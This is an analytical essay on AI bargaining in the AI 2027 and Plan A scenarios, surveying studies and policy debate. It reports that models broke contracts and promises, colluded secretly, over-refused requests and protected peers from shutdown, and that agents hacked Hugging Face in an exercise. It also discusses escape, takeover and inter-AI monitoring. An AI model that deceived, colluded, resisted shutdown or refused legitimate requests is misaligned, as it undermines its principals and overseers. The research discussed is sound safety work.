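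A known end date can cause trouble because nobody has to fear retaliation after the last round, which makes striking in that round more attractive. Players who expect this have less reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. A takeover would also leave nobody able to retaliate, as with Fearon's gunslingers. Agent-4 and Deep-2 face something like a deadline too, since America will soon overtake them.

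*Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, is a poor test of how AIs would behave when war destroys much of what they are fighting over, because its scoring encouraged war. Players accepted only one of 14 peace offers, three of 46 ceasefires and three of 59 ultimatums. But a victory was worth three points and peace gave each side one, so the two players together got more from a war with a winner than from peace. In Fearon's terms, there was usually no bargaining range, and refusing peace was often sensible. If a loss was worth nothing, a player should have refused whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of winning.

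Payne's prompts also encouraged aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable, and some told an aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. In every game about a shift in power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. This reasoning matches Fearon's account of preventive war, but the prompts came close to suggesting it. The models may also have been imitating the Cold War strategists in their training data. Agent-5, which fears losing everything in a failed takeover, would have far more reason for caution than a model playing a leader in a game.

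Some dangers in these games do not depend on the players' motives. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of Payne's games, and only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended. If a rival's drone attacked without orders, a superintelligence would likewise not know that the attack was unintended unless it could inspect the rival's systems.

The games also give no reason to think that copies of one model will keep the peace if their roles make them rivals. When two copies of Claude played each other, nuclear weapons were in use by the fourth turn, and one copy had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using any.

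### Keeping promises

The AIs in *AI 2027* do not trust each other to keep a bargain, and experiments suggest that their distrust would be justified. In the catering experiment, Sajja and Zimmermann paired models with a partner that honoured its side of the contract. The models broke the contract for extra profit in 16 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the model and setting. They still did so when the contract was easy to fulfil. Telling them not to, or giving them institutional reasons to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent but also considerably reduced their profit.

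*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested a simpler kind of promise, in which models publicly announced what they would do in a game and then privately chose whether to do it. The researchers identified every case in which a model could gain by breaking its word, and who else would gain or lose. They concluded that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

Even a model that tries to keep its promises may misjudge who can release it from them. Normally, only the person to whom a promise was made can do so. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether models follow this rule in group chats. Smaller models tended to keep promises even after the right person had released them. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped their promises when anyone in the chat directly told them to. Nearly all the models also resumed a promise when a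 bystander said it was back in force.

Consensus-1 would need to be much better at ignoring later orders. This weakness is probably easier to fix than a willingness to cheat, because developers deliberately train chatbots to follow the instructions of people in the conversation.

Outside enforcement seems to help. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a board game in which two players each try to reach a goal by paying coloured chips to cross coloured squares. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they need each other's help. A player can promise to pay for its partner's later moves, but nothing stops it from breaking the promise once the partner has helped.

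The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts before the game began. They tried three kinds:

- Players could agree on particular squares that each would pay for. A program made the payments automatically, and a player that had run out of the promised chips scored zero.
- Players could make a similar agreement in ordinary language. Another model read the whole negotiation whenever someone moved and decided whether the agreement covered that move.
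- Players could promise each other some of the points they would earn for reaching the goal, and a program transferred the points at the end.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. They did poorly on boards where only one player needed help, since the stronger player had little reason to give any. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

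The second kind of contract is closest to Consensus-1, which has to interpret an agreement as well as carry it out. But in the board game, the researchers supply an enforcer that neither player can influence. The experiment therefore supports the idea that AIs would benefit from an enforcer, but does not show that rivals could build one they both trust.

### Reading each other's programs

A party can also make its promise believable by showing the other side the program that will carry it out. Game theorists have studied this idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so without a way to commit, both defect and get 1 point.

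Suppose that each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3 points. A player that submitted anything else would face defection and could get no more than 1. Game theorists call this stable pair of programs a program equilibrium. It lets self-interested players cooperate even if nobody enforces the deal and they never meet again.

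Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read such programs well enough. They gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just relying on labels. Models predicted programs less accurately when the programs made random choices.

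The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each match, the players could read their opponents' programs and write new ones. Players instructed to deceive where it would help them wrote programs with feints and tried to exploit their opponents, but they did not score much higher than the players they faced.

This is encouraging for AIs that want to check a successor they build together. In an earlier example, no division of the prize would satisfy both AIs unless their successor had more than an 80 per cent chance of working. They would only just meet that condition if they could judge its design as reliably as o4-mini judged these programs. But people wrote the 239 programs to play a game, whereas Agent-5 might try to hide a flaw in the successor's design from a suspicious reader.

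A short program is also far easier to read than a neural network. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lists model weights, software, company bylaws and constitutions as things that parties might show each other. It notes that the classical theory assumes every program receives an exact copy of its opponent. But an AI could show a rival a simple program while hiding its own reasoning, and later replace the program. The special chips in *AI 2027* are meant to make the program permanent, but none of these experiments tests that part of the plan.

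More intelligent AIs would probably be better at reading designs, but also at hiding flaws in them. These results don't show which skill would improve faster.

### Loyalty to principals and to other AIs

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, two AIs conspire against the people they work for. AI negotiators can also fail the people they represent without conspiring against them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 models in 75 conversations in which they represented one person while talking to another. Some models leaked information that the person they represented wanted to keep private, while others refused requests they should have accepted. No model did well on both counts. The researchers tried two remedies, but each reduced one problem while making the other worse.

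The researchers argue that this trade-off is a structural limit. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from models from one period, since skilled human negotiators can usually keep a secret without refusing to talk. Still, the result makes it harder to imagine a current model bargaining for its principal as well as Safer-4 does.

Models are fairly willing to conspire when given the means. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered models playing competitive games a tool for secretly working together against the other players. Across twelve models, acceptance depended heavily on how the researchers worded the offer. Some models refused the tool when the researchers openly called the advantage unfair, but accepted it when the wording was neutral. Recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 behaved the same way.

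The victims here were rival players, however, and the models' principals might well have been pleased. A company whose agent secretly fixed prices with a competitor's agent could profit from it. DeepCent-2 instead makes a deal at the expense of the government it is supposed to serve. An AI would have no reason to do that unless it had goals of its own, and the experiments mostly give models their goals. *Colosseum* (2026), which measures collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate, uses prompts and other means to make some agents act as if they had a separate, collusive goal. It puts collusion that arises without such prompting in its own category.

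Outside the laboratory, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated in July 2026 in ways the company had not sanctioned, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). These agents were working on the same kind of task for one developer. Unlike Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI, they didn't have to settle a conflict between different goals before they could work together.

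*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* provides the closest evidence of AIs siding with one another against people. The study gave models tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. All the models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other AI against their users' wishes. Nobody had given them that goal, which sets this study apart from most of the others.

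This behaviour does not look like bargaining, because the models received nothing in return for protecting the other AI and agreed on no terms with it. Fortune (2026) reported several explanations that the researchers had considered. The models might have learned from human writing to protect others, might dislike harming other agents in general, or might feel something like solidarity with other AIs.

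These explanations would affect the scenarios differently. If AIs really did favour one another, rivals might find it easier to cooperate against humans than Fearon's model suggests. A general reluctance to cause harm could protect humans as well. A habit copied from human writing might disappear in an AI that had worked out its own goals, as Agent-4 is trying to do.

The models may also have recognised the kind of story they were in. The tests in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) were set at a fictional company called OpenBrain, as in *AI 2027*. A model trained on that scenario could have associated the name with AIs that conspire against their developers. Repeating the tests with a different company name would show whether the name affected the results.

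## Whether the scenarios brought AI bargaining into wider discussion

Far more people came across *AI 2027* than discussed the deals in its endings. By 2026, the forecast was familiar enough that a researcher used its fictional company in a safety test.

### The audience for *AI 2027*

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Team members also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on the American broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Two mainstream Chinese platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, carried an article about the forecast. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the forecast.

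Many of these people may never have reached the deals, which come only in the two endings. Kokotajlo's announcement on LessWrong and the copy Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum reproduced only the first half of the story, which does not include Consensus-1.

### What readers argued about

Kokotajlo and colleagues soon collected eleven published reactions and replied to them. Five were mainly about how fast AI would improve, and two others raised this among other complaints. The technology writer Azeem Azhar, for example, calculated that tariffs could add 15 to 17 per cent to the cost of a leading datacentre. The blogger Steve Newman pointed out that the scenario requires AI research to become about 250 times faster, which a single bottleneck could prevent. The poker players Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova disagreed about how easily an AI could manipulate people.

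In the team's summaries, none of the eleven reactions was about the deals between AIs. The team chose the sample and kept its summaries short, so the original reactions may have said more. One reaction was a page-by-page video recap of the scenario, which presumably covered the endings.

Even Dai, who had written about AI mergers since 2008, asked instead why Agent-4 let OpenBrain lock its shared memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics.

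The team also invited sceptics to bet against the forecast. Most of the offers were about whether AI would start improving itself explosively in 2027 or 2028, which is sensible to bet on because both sides will soon know who won. Nobody can check a prediction about how two superintelligences would divide space until both exist, and perhaps not even then if they kept the deal secret. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming also have little reason to argue about how it would bargain.

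The team answered similar questions from readers on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog. Readers asked whether today's kind of AI could ever become superintelligent, whether investors would keep paying for datacentres, and why robots and medicine advance so much faster than chip-making in the story.

The January 2026 scenario, whose climax is a deal, had a smaller audience but drew many comments for its size. It has 71 likes and 44 comments on the AI Futures Project blog, compared with 178 likes and 59 comments for an update on AI timelines published eleven days earlier. Some of the comments were about the bargaining itself, such as why Deep-1 would risk merging with a more intelligent AI, so people do seem willing to discuss these deals when a story centres on them.

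### Research after *AI 2027*

A few works clearly draw on *AI 2027*. Gatlen's post put probabilities on the bargain in the race ending, and Veld took Consensus-1 from the forecast for his own scenario. Özcan and colleagues may also have had the forecast in mind when they invented Descendent, which appeared three months later and works in much the same way, but the two groups could have arrived at the idea separately.

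Other research predates *AI 2027*, including the Center on Long-Term Risk's agendas, Oesterheld's surrogate goals, and Hammond and colleagues' report. The Center's 2026 work on safe Pareto improvements continues this research and would probably exist without the scenarios. Experiments with agents that buy, sell and sign contracts also have a more immediate purpose, since companies already want to use such agents.

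Some money has gone to a related problem, how governments could check each other's AI projects. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a post about the *AI 2027* team's next scenario, Alexander says he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the technology for such checks. The scenario depends on that technology.

### Plan A gives the bargaining to governments

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends that humans make a deal before AIs can make one. The AI Futures Project credits it to Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who all worked on *AI 2027*, and to Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander wrote some of the text but chose not to be an author, partly so that he could discuss it more freely.

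In the story, America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from cheating. In the late 2020s, a series of frightening incidents convinces the American government that it has lost control of the race. The president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it shares some of these fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

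Neither country trusts the other, so the team tries to design a deal that is safe even if the other side cheats as much as it can. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps.

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is fairly easy because only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them.
2. They find the existing chips by looking for large datacentres and tracing sales records. The team estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent.
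3. They move the chips to licensed datacentres, where each side's auditors and monitoring devices can see what the other is doing.

From the early 2030s, both countries let companies train better AIs, up to a limit the countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

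| | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who bargains | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | The American and Chinese governments |
| When | July 2028, after superintelligence | The late 2020s, before superintelligence |
| What they settle | Who gets which parts of space, and who controls the Earth | How fast AI may improve, and who may inspect what |
| Who or what enforces the deal | Consensus-1 | Inspectors, and each side's power to destroy the other's datacentres |
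| Who knows the terms | The two AIs and the White House | Both governments and the public |

The earlier date changes what each side can expect if there is no deal. In *AI 2027*, human leaders could in theory refuse the AIs' treaty, but they were already relying on AIs to predict the consequences. In Plan A, governments bargain while they can still switch off the machines. The governments also share an interest that Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 did not, because both governments could lose everything to an AI that either one builds.

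It is less certain that China would feel this way. In written testimony to Congress in April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, said that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI to boost a wide range of industries, not to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Chan, 2026). A government with that goal might not see itself as losing a race.

The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that America leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, while China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A confident, rising country might not accept one of the most intrusive treaties in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but America would have more.

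### Verification and the will to keep a deal

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's main objection is that verification can show that a state is cheating but does not give it a reason to stay in the deal. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks Washington would refuse these concessions, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

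To illustrate when verification helps, suppose, using invented numbers, that racing is worth 0.5 to America, a deal that China honours is worth 0.6, and a deal on which China secretly cheats is worth 0.1. If America thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China will cheat, the deal is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and America prefers to race. If inspections cut that chance to 5 per cent, the deal is worth 0.575, and America prefers to sign. But if even an honest deal is worth only 0.45 to America because it gives away too much, America prefers to race even with perfect inspections.

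Verification can make a deal possible when fear of cheating had prevented one, but Friedman is right that it cannot do so when the sides object to the terms themselves.

The terms can also become unacceptable later, as power shifts or leaders change. Friedman notes that Plan A's authors individually give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years at about 48 per cent. Combined with that risk, even the highest estimate implies only about an 8 per cent chance that a deal is adopted and still working well after ten years.

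Plan A aims to use the time the deal provides, without assuming that the deal will last forever. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. He also notes that a country could secretly use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss, although the team calculates that the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

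#### Destroying a cheat's datacentres

To deter cheating, each country builds its new datacentres where its rival can easily destroy them, America in Mongolia and China in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted permission. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique published by the research group Forethought, explains why so much depends on the deal holding. The deal holds back AI software but lets the world's stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The team estimates that ten times as many chips would make an explosion in AI capabilities about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day. A commenter objected that some experiments take time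 however many chips are available, so these figures are probably too extreme, but the direction seems right.

Forethought worries most that the victim of cheating would not retaliate. If America broke the deal and China destroyed American datacentres, America would destroy China's in return. To prevent rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start such an exchange, but under this deal that reluctance would let the cheat go unpunished.

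Retaliating might also leave China further behind. By 2040, America would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China 20 per cent. But each country stores some chips where its rival cannot reach them, and America has ten times as many stored chips as China. If China retaliated, it would go from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth.

It would still make sense for China to retaliate if it were afraid enough of American AI. Suppose China would lose half of everything it values if it retaliated. If it did nothing, it would lose everything if the American AI were misaligned and nothing otherwise. China should then retaliate only if it thinks misalignment is more likely than not. A later president or general secretary may be less worried than the one who signed the deal.

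Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the datacentres automatically when they detect a violation. This commitment device would make the threat more believable and give AI some of the role that Consensus-1 has in *AI 2027*, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone could intervene. A dangerous training run is also harder to identify than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts may disagree about whether the run is dangerous. Friedman also fears that such exposed datacentres would tempt each side to strike first.

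The team replied to its LessWrong critic that openness and the threat of destruction, even without many other rules, would be much better than an uncontrolled race. That is reasonable if a failed deal leaves the world roughly where it started, but if the deal fails and nobody destroys the extra chips, the new race could be far more dangerous than the original.

#### Who decides what the deal forbids

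Plan A has few rules for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning while they work, and American regulators want to ban the method. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China concedes. In general, a practice ends when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

The LessWrong critic calls this half a deal, because agreements normally exist to replace such contests of strength with a procedure. The critic also suspects that the procedure was left out deliberately, since any that suited America would probably not suit China. The AIs' bargain in *AI 2027* also allocates shares according to power. Relying on relative power is riskier for two governments that cannot calculate who would win and can each wreck the other's economy.

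The team answered that it had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. Such a proposal could perhaps start with the smaller steps Friedman recommends, such as limited inspections, outside arbitration and concessions that either side can reverse.

#### AIs that need few chips

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs many of them. In the AI Futures Project discussion on LessWrong, one reader expected researchers to find an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research, whereas Plan A makes that research public. Another commenter replied that American and Chinese officials would still know about the algorithm and could each run it in secret.

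Alexander accepts that deals of this kind become impossible once an ordinary university could train a dangerous AI. Plan A is meant to slow progress toward that point. In the discussion, the team replied that a complete halt to AI development, which it calls Plan S, might be even better. A halt would need more political will, and covert projects would threaten it too.

Political will to limit AI may come late. One sceptical reader on Astral Codex Ten promised to support international limits if AI raised annual economic growth above 10 per cent or unemployment above 20 per cent. In *AI 2027*, the decisive progress happens inside one company within months, so AIs might already be negotiating without a government that waited for numbers like these.

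### Bargains with AIs in Plan A

Plan A allows for some bargaining with AIs. It recommends that humans be ready to trade with an AI that escapes or comes close to escaping, instead of treating it only as an enemy.

Such a trade could require little from humans. Suppose an escaped AI has a 2 per cent chance of taking over the world and gets nothing if it fails. It should accept any certain reward that it values at more than 2 per cent of a takeover. If it thinks there is only a one in five chance that humans will keep their promise, though, the reward must be worth more than 10 per cent. Humans could therefore offer a much smaller reward if they were trustworthy or found some way to bind themselves to their promise.

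Paying AIs that escape also gives other AIs a reason to escape. Humans could reduce this problem by offering more to an AI that admits to unwanted goals while it is still under control. That AI would have less leverage than an escaped one, so it would depend even more on humans keeping their word.

Plan A also relies on AIs from different companies and countries to watch one another and report suspicious behaviour to people. This guards against a single misaligned AI, but the rivals might prefer to cooperate with each other, as Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI do. The peer-preservation experiments add to this worry. Plan A's defences include tests with deliberately misaligned AIs and human checks on the AIs' written reasoning, and its AIs are much less capable than Agent-5. These defences would need to work against groups of AIs as well as individual ones.

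Alexander expects that once researchers have solved alignment, countries, companies or individuals will align AIs with their own values, and the AIs will openly settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". Each AI would act for its principal, as Safer-4 does, but the principals would still struggle to judge whether they had received a fair share.

Around 2040, people also give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of overturning the settlement, while elected leaders and other officials continue to make ordinary policy. For example, an AI could refuse to launch a nuclear attack for a leader attempting a coup. Like Consensus-1, it would guarantee the settlement and no government could overrule it, but humans would have had several years to check it first.

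The team moved its ideas about dividing galaxies by auction to an epilogue and a supplement because, according to Alexander, it feared the subject would put off policymakers in Washington. This may be good politics, but it keeps the question of who gets what away from the people most likely to have to decide it.

A commenter under the LessWrong critique argued that governments strong enough to carry out Plan A, the human deal, would choose a version that gave them more power, just as several misaligned superintelligences would agree among themselves to exclude humans. The critic was especially worried that officials could read almost everything people ask their AIs. The team replied that the alternatives would be worse, because Plan A spreads advanced AI among more companies and countries and lets the public see how developers train it.

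### The American and Chinese governments begin to talk

The nearest real negotiation is much more modest than the deals in the scenarios. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They met again in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the next talks would take place in November.

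US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the US-China talks on AI could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In a speech on 10 November, he added that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected the dialogue to move forward in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet the following week, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

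None of this limits how fast either country may develop AI or lets one inspect the other's datacentres. It is closer to the gradual approach Friedman prefers, which includes crisis hotlines and shared tests. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage. He said that America leads but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

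Vance had read *AI 2027* by then, but that is weak evidence that the scenario influenced the talks. Officials and analysts gave more immediate reasons for the talks, such as AI-assisted hacking. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country was a likely example.

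For a channel to be useful, the other side would also have to believe the warnings sent through it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a hotline would have delivered America's warning about DeepCent-2 faster, but Beijing would still have needed a way to check the warning without relying on American AI or on DeepCent-2.
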